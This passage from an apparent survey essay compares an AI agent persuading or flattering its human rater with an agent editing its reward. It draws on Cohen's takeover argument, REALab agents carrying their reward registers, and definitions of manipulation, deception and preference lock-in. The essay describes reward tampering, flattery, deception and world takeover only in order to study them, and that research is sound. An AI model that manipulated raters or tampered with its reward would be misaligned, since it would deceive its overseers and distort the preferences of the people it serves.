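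That answer weakens the grizzly bear argument, but it does not refute the third premise. An assistant can acquire a habit of flattery without knowing what a rating is. Compliments accompany higher scores, as redness accompanied the goal, so by Turner's own account training strengthens them. His argument does give a reason to expect flattery more often than database edits, because compliments appear in ordinary answers from the beginning, while an agent usually has to look for a way to edit a database. This is a difference in likelihood. It depends on what the agent tries, and developers reduce it when they give their agents access to databases.

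Turner limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly from reward, without the agent planning with a model of the world. He also writes that he has not analysed agents that begin as pretrained language models. These agents are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning starts, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

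Whether an agent flatters out of habit or to win approval makes little difference while a rater is scoring it, but may make a large difference afterwards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues that when no grader is present, the behaviour of an approval-seeking model is no longer tied to what its developers intend. Such a model may also score well on alignment tests because it is good at pleasing graders, so the tests would not distinguish it from a model that will behave well without a grader.

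### Two accounts of the same data

The fourth premise is that the agent's data don't show which route its designers intended. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne developed this point in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains it using the example of a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 measuring how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

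Two accounts of the reward fit everything the agent has seen. In the *distal* account, the reward is the number on the box, and in the *proximal* account, it is the number the camera sees. ("Distal" means far from the agent's own computation, and "proximal" means close to it.) The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal account. From then on, the agent gets the most reward by controlling what the camera sees, whatever happens to the world.

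The argument needs several assumptions, which Cohen defends in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Four of them lead to the test:

- The agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands when information is worth its cost.
- It does not start with a strong bias towards the distal account.
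- A test would cost little according to either account.

Two more assumptions lead to Cohen's conclusion that such an agent would take over the world to protect its reward. The first is that an agent with enough available actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. The second is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents in any contest it can win. The comparison between persuasion and editing does not depend on these two assumptions.

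Cohen expects that the argument does not apply to some agents. For a program that has only ever played chess, the hypothesis that winning brings reward is far simpler than the hypothesis that it lives on Earth, where a computer simulates chess and records the result, so it would have no reason to test the second. He doubts that the same is true of agents that do economically useful work, since they need to understand computers and people anyway.

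Cohen considers whether designers could show the agent examples of rewards that don't count, using a button that marks a reward as invalid. An agent could then adopt the account that reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. This account is slightly more complicated but fits the new data perfectly. He thinks it's worth investigating whether designers could complicate the proximal account so much that an agent would dismiss it.

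A rater adds another stage between the world and the agent. In his essay, Cohen discusses an AI that learns about truth from statements people have labelled. A label might show that the statement is true, that a person would judge it true, or that someone presses certain keys on a certain keyboard. A single mistaken label rules out the first interpretation.

The summarising assistant is in a similar position. Its scores might measure the quality of a summary, the rater's opinion of it or the number in the database. When the rater overlooks an error, the score matches her opinion better than it matches the quality. Her opinion and the stored number, however, always agree unless something alters the database. Ordinary training data therefore don't distinguish pleasing the rater from editing the record, but they already fit pleasing her better than writing a good summary. The fourth premise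 is too weak for persuasion, because the data favour the unintended route.

Turner's robot, which knows where its reward comes from but doesn't pursue it, suggests an objection to Cohen. Cohen replies with an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, the agent has to work out during the first few attempts what earns reward and then do that, which he regards as deliberately optimising reward. He argues that once the agent has found this strategy effective in new games, it would discover that the strategy works elsewhere too. The example shows convincingly that such an agent must learn where its reward comes from. It is weaker evidence that the agent would cheat, since a person can study her score to learn a new game without wanting to edit the file that stores the score.

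An agent could instead conclude from the paper in front of the camera that the camera has misled it. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes that natural minds treat reward this way. Reward signals give them evidence about a hidden quantity that they are trying to increase, much as signals from the retina give evidence about distance. A reward that an agent manufactures for itself is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion that we can discount once we know its source. A rational agent of this kind would have no reason to manufacture such a reward.

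This removes the incentive to edit the database more clearly than the incentive to persuade. If the hidden quantity is the accuracy of the summary, approval won by flattery is as misleading as an edited score, and the agent should discount both. But if it is whatever the rater prefers at the time, changing her preferences changes the quantity itself, so her later approval is good evidence of it. The agent also has to recognise which signals are misleading. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a learner whose real target is healthy eating but whose signal is sugar. The signal is wrong in a consistent direction, so simple learning from it never reaches the target, and the approval of a rater who always enjoys flattery has the same defect.

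Cohen thinks that one kind of agent has no incentive to edit its reward function. If designers give a planning agent its reward function as a known program, the agent doesn't need to learn how that program works. If its model of the world doesn't represent the program as something that can change, it will never plan to change it. No one can supply a rater as a known program, so the agent has to learn how she responds, and it would need that same knowledge to persuade her. Such an agent could therefore have an incentive to persuade the rater but none to edit the function.

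### Feedback as an object that the agent can move

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world, to study agents that can reach their own feedback. The agent's task is to collect apples. REALab stores the reward in a *register* made of two blocks, whereas a conventional simulator would send it through a channel that the agent can't touch. The distance between the blocks along one axis represents the reward, and the agent can push the blocks or carry them away.

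Suppose the base block is at position 0. To record a reward of 1, the simulator puts a second block at position 1. If the agent moves the second block, the reading is wrong until the simulator next writes a reward. If the agent moves the base block to −5, the reading becomes 6, and every later reward is also 5 too high because the simulator still places the second block relative to the base block's original position. The first error resembles a falsified rating, and the second resembles a lasting change in the rater's standard.

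An agent trained on these readings went straight to the registers and carried them around, ignoring the apples. Another agent received advice about the value of each action and always chose the action with the best immediate reading. It collected apples until it came close to a register, then picked it up. A third, which learned by imitating demonstrations, left the registers alone. In some experiments the registers were too far from the apples for agents to discover that moving them helped, and the researchers had to adjust the distance. This fits the calculation above, in which training cannot strengthen behavior an agent never tries.

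A register can represent a human supervisor, and a displaced block can represent either a false report of her opinion or a real change in her preferences. Kumar and colleagues argue that changing the reward function is no different from changing only its output if both produce the same observed feedback at every step. This is their reply to the objection that moving a block changes only the output, whereas changing the supervisor's preferences changes the function. From the feedback alone, an agent could not distinguish a rater who has come to love its summaries from a ratings file that someone keeps editing to raise the scores.

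The platform also shows why tampering is hard to define when feedback is part of the world. The researchers can measure how far a reading departs from the value the simulator wrote, but they say they have no principled way to separate an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to preserve the conditions its feedback needs. An agent might knock a block aside on its way to an apple, or the block might move without the agent's help. They give a similar example of a personal assistant that gets its feedback from a survey. Enlarging the text on the user's screen is mostly an ordinary service, but it influences the feedback if it makes part of the survey harder to notice.

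Applying their measure to people is even harder. The simulator records the value it wrote, but no one has a record of the score a rater would have given if the assistant had not influenced her beliefs and mood. The task and the feedback also overlap more. Kumar and colleagues expect accidental tampering to be easier to avoid when an agent handles inanimate objects than when it has to talk to its supervisor. An agent in the simulator can walk around the register to reach the apples, but a summarising assistant can't avoid the rater in the same way, because its whole task is to produce text for her to read.

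### The same incentive for honest work

The four premises support the conclusion that if a rater's state affects the reward and the agent's outputs affect her state, the reward itself gives the agent no incentive to avoid influencing her just because she is a person. Differences between persuading her and editing the reward come from the setting: how often the agent tries a behaviour, how long its horizon is, what it has to model and what it can reach. These can make persuasion either more or less likely than editing.

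The same reasoning applies to the first row of the table. A more accurate summary, like the repaired spreadsheet, wins approval partly by changing what the rater believes about it. Someone who condemns flattery and database edits, but not honest work, needs a further premise about which changes to a person are wrong.

Two changes that produce identical rewards can also affect the rater very differently. If the assistant raises her stored scores, she still wants complete summaries, and she can complain when she discovers the false numbers. If it instead teaches her to value brevity, the database contains the scores she meant to give, and she may see nothing to complain about. Some people would consider this worse than the edit because she has lost the standard by which she would have objected, while others would say she has simply changed her mind.

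## Where a line might be drawn: causal route, intention, deception and consent

An accurate summary, a compliment and a database edit can all raise the same score. Anyone who approves of the summary but objects to the compliment needs a test that distinguishes the two. Researchers have proposed tests based on how the reward reaches the agent, what the agent gains or intends, and what the affected person knows or agrees to.

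### The route from action to reward

Under one test, based on the causal influence diagram, the agent may earn reward by changing the state of the world but not by changing the parameter that determines how that state is scored. In Everitt and colleagues' gridworld, pushing a diamond into the goal area passes, but flipping the sign of a setting fails. Repairing a spreadsheet formula also passes, because the formula is part of the world, but editing the ratings database fails.

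The test works poorly when the task is to change somebody's mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reinforcement learning system that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises. The system has an incentive to change what the pupil believes, and it would be useless if it did not act on it.

A defender of the test could treat the pupil's knowledge of fractions as part of the state and her standards for rating a lesson as part of the parameter. The tutor could then earn a good rating by teaching her fractions, but not by lowering her standards. This division works here because an exam can measure her knowledge without relying on her opinion of the tutor.

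Therapy is harder to classify. Suppose a depressed man judges almost everything in his life to be pointless, including his sessions with a therapy chatbot, and wants the chatbot to help him stop judging things that way. If it succeeds, he will rate the sessions higher, partly because they helped and partly because he now rates everything higher. The change he asked for is in the parameter, so by this test the chatbot tampers with its reward whenever the therapy works.

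The modeller also decides how to divide a person's mind into parts, and the agent may not divide it the same way. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that an AI system may not represent a person's beliefs and preferences separately. Its planning might then not look like planning to influence a mind, even if it does influence one.

True and false information can also affect reward by the same causal route. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) describes a game in which a signaller knows whether a hidden number is 0, 1 or 2, and another player sees the signal and bets on the number. The signaller gains when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it can gain more from a particular wrong bet. Honest and dishonest signals both affect the signaller's payoff through the other player's bet. Training that ignored this route prevented the signaller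 from learning either to lie or to inform the other player.

### Incentives and side effects

Under another test, a change in the person is unacceptable if the agent gains from it, that is, if the agent has an instrumental control incentive over the change. Side effects are acceptable. For example, an assistant fails the test if it compliments a rater because compliments raise its score, but passes if its long, accurate summary happens to tire her.

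Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use a broader notion of incentive that includes side effects. They compare what happens to a person with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Let $H_t$ again stand for the person's beliefs, mood and preferences at step $t$, and let $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ be the *inaction policy*, under which the system does nothing at every step. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if

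$$\Pr(H_0, \dots, H_{T-1} \mid \pi) \neq \Pr(H_0, \dots, H_{T-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for the objective exerts that influence, whether or not the agent gains anything by doing so.

They illustrate the gap between the two notions with an objective that rewards only randomness. For an example with invented numbers, suppose that on each visit an app shows a user nothing, a news item, a sports item or an enraging post. Its reward is the entropy of its policy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are. Entropy is highest, at 2 bits, when each of the four options has a probability of 1/4. Suppose also that a single enraging post makes the user angry for a long time, and that she would have stayed calm without the app. After ten visits under the highest-entropy policy, the probability that she has seen at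 least one such post is $1 - (3/4)^{10}$, or about 94%, compared with zero under the inaction policy.

Choosing evenly among the four options is the only optimal policy, so by the broader definition this objective creates an incentive to influence her. But the app gains nothing from her anger, since the entropy of its choices would still be 2 bits if a friend calmed her down. No causal path runs from the app's choice through her mood to its reward, so the app has no instrumental control incentive over her mood.

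Carroll, Foote and colleagues call an incentive "direct" if the agent can raise its own reward by changing the person, and say the influence in the randomness example arises "indirectly" from the objective. This distinction is different from the one between editing a reward and persuading a rater. An assistant that flatters a rater for a higher score influences its reward indirectly, through a person, but has what they call a direct incentive to do so.

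They chose the broader definition because they doubt that side effects are generally milder than changes that benefit the agent. The user of the random app is just as angry as she would be if her anger brought the app clicks. But the broader definition can miss an incentive that the narrower one includes. Suppose an app gets clicks only from calm users, so it shows only quiet posts, and the user would have been calm anyway. The app doesn't change her mood, so it has no incentive for influence in the broader sense. It still has an instrumental control incentive over her mood, because it would lose clicks by making her angry.

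Neither definition distinguishes good influence from bad. A maths tutor, for example, has a control incentive over what the pupil knows, and also teaches her things she would not otherwise have learned. Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept this, and say that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

The broader definition also requires specifying what the absence of the system means. For a social media feed, Carroll, Chan and colleagues say it could mean random recommendations, posts in reverse chronological order, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. For a summarising assistant, the comparison is clearer but less useful. A person who has not read the summary knows less about the report, so every informative summary counts as influencing her.

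### What the agent intends

An agent may never act on an incentive, for instance because it had too little training to discover the opportunity. Some researchers therefore ask what the agent intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* defines an agent as intending to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were that other action guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get the money anyway. The destruction of the car was a side effect, since he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to burn regardless.

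The formal version compares the agent's policy $\pi$ with an alternative $\hat\pi$. In simplified form, the agent intends the outcomes of a set of variables $Y$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\mathcal{U}_{Y_\pi}\big]$$

and no smaller set satisfies the inequality. The right-hand side is the utility the alternative would earn if the variables in $Y$ still took the values they have under $\pi$. The requirement that the set be as small as possible keeps Alice's car out of it. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome, because an agent does not intend what would have happened whatever it did.

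In the earlier example, the assistant's summaries score 7 with a compliment and 6 without. Suppose the whole difference comes from the rater's mood. A plain summary would then also score 7 if her mood were guaranteed to be as good without the compliment, so an assistant that chose the compliment for the higher score intended to improve her mood. The random app did not intend to make its user angry, because holding her mood fixed would not make any other policy as random.

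The test is less helpful when good and bad methods achieve the same goal. The paper describes a recommender that earns 1 if a user watches and 0 otherwise. Half the users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, but all of them will watch addictive content. The recommender can earn the maximum either by matching each user's preference or by showing everyone addictive content. Compared with a policy of always showing comedy, which earns 0.5 on average, both policies intentionally cause the drama lovers to watch. A critic who objects only to the addictive content has to explain what is wrong with that way of getting people to watch.

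A rule against intentional flattery would not cover an assistant that flatters out of habit, which Alex Turner's account of reinforcement learning allows. Such an assistant might keep complimenting a rater whose good mood and high score were already certain, so its behaviour would give no evidence that it intended to bring about either one.

People disagree about how much intention manipulation requires, even when the manipulator is human. Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who thinks a manipulator need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about the means. They also note that manipulating a financial market requires intent under US law but not under UK law.

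*The Reasons that Agents Act* also offers a way to test intention from behaviour alone, by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the agent then acts differently. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". The model hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped hinting once the user had mentioned a banana, and carried on if the user mentioned an apple instead. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", the model first steered the conversation towards monkeys.

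Another example shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the refusal implies that the model had intended to teach him, but the paper offers two other explanations. The model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or the name may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. The same problem would arise if an engineer told an assistant that its rating was already settled, to see whether it stopped flattering. The assistant might stop because it no longer needed approval, or because the remark changed its behaviour in some other way.

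### Deception

Most people object to lying more readily than to influence in general. Sahbane and colleagues use a definition of deception that Ward developed with Tom Everitt and others. A signaller deceives a target about a statement if three conditions hold:

- The signaller intentionally causes the target's decision.
- The target believes the statement, and it is false.
- The signaller does not believe the statement.

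This definition also bases beliefs on behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the statement is false.

In their example, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength, but its opponent sees only whether it defends or retreats. The opponent wants to attack only a weak army. The army gains 2 points if the opponent does not attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The opponent attacks if and only if the army retreats. A weak army therefore earns 1 point by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends, and the opponent treats it as strong.

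If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak army would prefer to retreat, since it would then earn 3. It therefore defends to prevent an attack. The opponent acts on a false belief that the army does not share, so the army deceives the opponent.

The definition also separates two versions of the spreadsheet assistant. If the assistant has found the faulty formula but tells the user that her totals are right so that she will approve, it deceives her. If it has overlooked the fault and confidently tells her the same thing, it does not deceive her, because it shares her mistake. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, instead describes deception as inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit the system, and bases its formal definition on research into animal signals. Because that description refers to what benefits the system and not to what the system believes, it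 could also cover confident errors that persist because raters reward confidence.

True statements can deceive. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who mentions real, recent plane crashes to keep another person from boarding a flight. But much of the influence on a rater involves no false belief. A joke can put her in a generous mood, and a compliment on her judgement may be true. An assistant can also teach her to value brevity above completeness without misleading her, because it changes what she wants. For this reason, Carroll, Chan and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation.

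### Hidden influence

A well-timed joke may work better if the rater does not notice its effect on her marks. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) define manipulation as hidden influence that subverts another person's power to decide. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. The manipulation must also be intentional, so the definition is hard to apply to an AI system, whose intentions are difficult to identify.

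The definition distinguishes a compliment slipped in to lift a rater's mood from a note arguing that the missing findings are unimportant. The rater can see what the note is for and check its argument. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) draws a similar contrast between persuasion, which can offer reasons that a person consciously evaluates, and manipulation, which often bypasses that evaluation. A recommender might manipulate a user by drawing her into a long video series that she keeps watching only because of the time she has already spent on it.

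Some manipulation is open, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists nagging among manipulative tactics, along with letting a friend know that you will sulk if she chooses wrongly. Both work only if the other person notices them. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a philosophical paper, counterexamples have seriously undermined the account of manipulation as hidden influence.

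Carroll, Chan and colleagues still think covertness is probably necessary. On their view, influence that a person notices and accepts is persuasion, and influence that she notices but does not accept is coercion. Nagging does not fit this division well, because they also cite a definition of coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option, and a user whose assistant pleads for a better rating can still give a bad one.

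Researchers also have no agreed test of whether an influence is hidden. They could ask people whether they noticed it, but people may be wrong about how a system works, and the question can prompt them to answer yes. The system's designers may not understand its methods either. It is also unclear whether a hidden influence requires a person to be unaware that a system is operating, how it makes decisions, or how its developers trained it. If not knowing how it makes decisions is enough, most AI systems already influence people covertly.

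Carroll, Chan and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties and doubt that one answer could fit every context. They suggest measuring how well people understand the system as a rough proxy. They also argue that making systems less covert would reduce unwanted manipulation, whether or not covertness belongs in the definition, because people who know more about a system can make better decisions about using it. This is a good argument for transparency, but it does not help decide whether a particular compliment was manipulative.

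The moral claim behind the definition is also disputed. Susser and his co-authors object to hidden influence because they think it undermines people's autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that only empirical tests could show that manipulative technology makes people less autonomous.

### Consent

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, think that people can be manipulated even when they know what is happening and how it works, and that what matters is permission. Their starting point is *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences. One example is a guilty pleasure, such as a film someone enjoys but wishes she didn't. Another comes from one of the two authors, who dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out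 on mushroom dishes. People also care how their preferences change, and usually welcome changes they bring about themselves by learning or trying things.

Suppose two people come to like mushrooms through the recipes on the same cooking app, but only one of them had asked for this change. The causal diagram, the app's incentives and the final preferences can be the same in both cases, so Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis alone cannot separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They propose that a recommender predict how an item would change a user and ask her permission before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content.

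The way the app asks can affect the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences while answering a question about them. People are more willing to accept a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told its mortality rate, though the two figures carry the same information. An app that gains from a "yes" therefore has an incentive to find wording that produces one.

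The app might also influence the user's meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could first change what a user wants to want, and then change her ordinary preferences with her permission. They consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences, though events such as a chronic illness can change them. They leave open how easily a recommender could do so. Requiring consent to changes in meta-preferences would raise the same problem again, since people can have preferences about those too, and the app might influence them.

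Asking users afterwards whether they approve of a change in themselves, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest, is no safer. It would at least base the judgement on users' own reports, but a thorough enough change would also lead users to approve of it.

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that people's values can really change, that some of these changes are legitimate and others are not, and that the difference matters more as AI systems become better able to cause such changes. Ammann judges a change's legitimacy by how it came about, especially how far the person directed it and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it, rather than by whether the new values are better.

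For example, one rater might come to prefer short summaries after taking an editing course, and another might come to prefer them because her assistant praised her each time she gave one a high mark. Both may end up with the same standard and be equally happy with it, but only the first rater directed the change. Ammann is also concerned about AI systems that block legitimate changes to people's values. If an assistant benefited from a rater's current standards and discouraged her from taking the course for that reason, it would be interfering with her values by keeping them the same.

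Self-direction comes in degrees, however. A rater might watch an editing video that her feed happened to suggest, enjoy it, and then look for more. She would have found most of the videos herself, though the first came from her feed.

### Degrees of influence

If no sharp line works, a designer could instead measure how much damage an influence does, for example by checking how well the rating still tracks what it is supposed to measure. Suppose raters give accurate summaries 8 points on average and inaccurate ones 4. Training favours accuracy because of this 4-point gap. The table gives invented figures for three ways an assistant might change the gap.

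| What the assistant does | Average score if accurate | Average score if inaccurate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the summary | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Shows the rater how to check the figures | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Compliments her | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Makes the scoring program always return 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Ranking the three influences by the gap puts them in the order most people would. The gap also explains why teaching the rater can be acceptable even though it changes her, since showing her how to check figures makes her a better judge.

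The measure works only if someone has decided what the rating is for, so it cannot show whether a change in the rater's standard is an improvement. It also leaves out effects on the rater that don't impair her judgement. For example, a chatbot could make a user dependent on its company while her ratings of its accuracy stayed reliable.

Influence can also be judged by how easily someone can notice, resist or reverse it. An engineer can restore an altered score from a backup, and a rater's good mood may wear off by the evening, but nobody can restore the standards she held before weeks of steady encouragement. Designers therefore have a reason to be more careful with people than with files, but a lasting influence isn't necessarily wrong. Few people would object to teaching a child to read, although she can't easily unlearn it and can hardly help reading a sign in front of her.

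Kanwal and Tran also treat influence as something to regulate by degree. They want AI systems to keep changes in people's preferences coherent, grounded in good information, endorsed on reflection, empowering and "bounded against manipulation". The last condition assumes that we can already recognise manipulation. Their evidence also suggests that influence cannot be eliminated entirely, so someone still has to decide how much change is too much. In experiments, people often valued an option more after choosing it, so asking a rater to compare two summaries may change her preferences.

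### Agent, person and designer

These tests can give different answers because they concern different parties. Control incentives and intentions concern the agent, while covertness, consent and reversibility concern the person affected. Deception concerns both, since it depends on what each believes. The broader incentive in Carroll, Foote and colleagues' work also concerns both, because it compares the agent's best policies with the course the person would otherwise have taken. The causal route and the accuracy of the rating depend on the designer, who decides which variables count as the task and what the rating is meant to measure.

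A rater may know that her assistant compliments her out of habit, enjoy the compliments, and have agreed to them. The assistant has no aim in giving them, and she has no grounds for complaint. But the developer wanted accurate summaries and is training the assistant on scores that reward compliments.

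## When the agent can change the preferences it is meant to serve

A personal assistant's task is to give its user what she wants, so if it changes what she wants, it changes the task as well as the rating.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. Alice then settles into eating fast food and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the first request.

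### One person with several reward functions

An ordinary Markov decision process has a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each state the person might be in, and call the result a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. Let $s_t$ be the state of the outside world at step $t$, and let $h_t$ be the state of the person, which covers her beliefs, mood, preferences and anything else that affects her judgements. The agent's action $a_t$ can change both:

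$$\Pr\big(s_{t+1},\, h_{t+1} \;\big|\; s_t,\, h_t,\, a_t\big)$$

The function $R_h(s, a)$ gives the reward the person would assign to action $a$ in state $s$ if she were in state $h$. This lets her judge actions the agent takes while she is in some other state, just as a sober woman can say whether a friend should give her the car keys when she is drunk. The earlier formula for a rater could not represent this, because it always used the score she would give in her state at the time.

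A policy is optimal with respect to $h$ if it earns the most reward as the person in state $h$ would score it:

$$\pi^*_h \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R_h(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The process is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every state of the person that the agent could bring about. If such a policy does exist, every version of the person agrees on it, so it is a natural choice for the designer. Otherwise the designer has to decide which version's scores count.

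The model also requires a baseline, the *natural reward evolution*, which is the probability distribution over the courses her reward functions could take under the inaction policy. It is a distribution because people also change by chance.

### Why scoring by current preferences favours converting Bob

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him conspiracy theories makes him a believer by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. His two reward functions are:

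| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | +100 |

Each version of Bob gives these scores regardless of which state Bob is in when the system acts. The original Bob would not want to see conspiracy theories even if he later came to believe them, while the believer would want to see them even if he later stopped believing. Never showing them is optimal for the original Bob and always showing them is optimal for the believer, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

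One natural objective is to score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward*. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning effectively use it, because each click reflects the user's state at the time of clicking. Its total is $\sum_t R_{h_t}(s_t, a_t)$. Bob starts with his original views, so the first conspiracy theory costs 100 points and each later one earns 100:

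| Optimisation horizon | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

At three steps, converting Bob immediately is the best policy. Mixed plans do worse. For example, waiting one step before converting him earns 10 − 100 + 100 = 10. Each step after the third widens the gap between converting him immediately and never converting him by another 90 points. An appendix table in the paper lists conversion as optimal at every horizon, but these rewards agree with the main text, which puts the threshold above two steps.

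A defender of real-time reward could argue that, if the numbers are right, the system did Bob a favour by making him far more satisfied than he ever was before, but this assumes that a point from one version of Bob is worth the same as a point from the other. Carroll and colleagues doubt that we can make such comparisons, and they construct a case in which making them leads the system to act against the preferences of both versions of a person. One version gives 5 points to inaction and 0 to influence, and the other gives 25 to inaction and 20 to influence, so both prefer inaction by 5 points. Yet over three steps, constant inaction earns 15 points, whereas influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A system that maximises total reward will therefore influence her, because doing so turns her into someone who gives higher scores.

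The defender might also say that if conversion were really so bad, the original Bob should have scored it much lower. For a horizon of 100 steps, he would have to score the first conspiracy theory below −8,900 to prevent his conversion. But if he may use more extreme scores to get the outcome he wants, so may the believer, who would respond by scoring later conspiracy theories above 100, and neither would ever have a reason to stop.

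### Scoring by the preferences the person had at the start

A designer could instead use the *initial reward*, which scores every step by the preferences Bob had at the start. Turning him into a believer would then no longer improve the system's score, so the system does not try to change him.

But if Bob is already a believer when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he happens to return to his original views, the system's best policy is to convert him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They give a similar example of a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a patient's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. Relearning a user's preferences from time to time may not help,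 because a user whose preferences the system has kept from changing will ask for more of the same.

Lock-in can also arise without an agent that optimises any reward. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model users whose assistants pull them towards a stored record of their past values. Let $V$ be a user's values, $M$ the assistant's record of them and $E$ the values that best suit current conditions. Without the model's terms for random change and other people's influence, the rules are

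$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha (M_t - V_t) + w (E_t - V_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda (V_t - M_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull, $w$ is how fast the user learns from her surroundings, and $\lambda$ is how fast the assistant updates its record. If $E$ moves by $v$ at each step, under these rules the user's values eventually trail it by $v(1 + \alpha/\lambda)/w$. With the invented numbers $v = 0.01$ and $w = 0.1$, she trails by 0.1 without an assistant. An assistant with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$ increases this to 0.5, but only to 0.14 if it updates ten times as fast ($\lambda = 0.5$).

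Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt to their users over time. They can describe the lag as harmful because their model includes $E$, a set of values that suits the environment best. Bob's case has no such standard, and an assistant that quickly adopts his latest preferences would go along with his new beliefs.

Scoring by initial preferences can even reward the agent for changing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man named Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he became a poet, he would hate it. Being a poet scores highly under his initial preferences, so the assistant maximizes its reward by motivating him to become one and then encouraging him to remain one forever. Under the preferences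 he has by then, each step he remains a poet is worth −10.

The assistant has no instrumental control incentive over Derek's preferences, because his later opinions don't affect its score. His misery is a side effect. Removing the path from a person's later preferences to the reward prevents the agent from changing those preferences to score better, but it also makes the agent indifferent to whether the person comes to hate the result.

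### Longer and shorter horizons

Researchers had disagreed about whether a short optimisation horizon protects people from influence. Some recommended short horizons, while others gave examples of influence that pays within a single step or that a longer horizon removes. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of lengthening the horizon:

- It makes more kinds of influence possible, since an agent that plans for five steps cannot carry out a scheme that takes ten.
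- It gives influence that is costly at first more time to pay off, as in Bob's case.
- It brings the later costs of influence into the agent's total, which can make the influence unprofitable.

Their Theorem 1 gives a general result about the second effect. It covers finite cases in which actions have deterministic outcomes, the person has only two possible reward functions, and a change from the first to the second is permanent. Suppose that, after the change, some policy earns a higher average real-time reward in the long run than any policy could earn without the change. Then, for a sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the person, because changing her loses a fixed amount of reward while the gain accumulates at every later step. The theorem does not quite cover Bob's case, because inaction restores his original views, but the same arithmetic applies.

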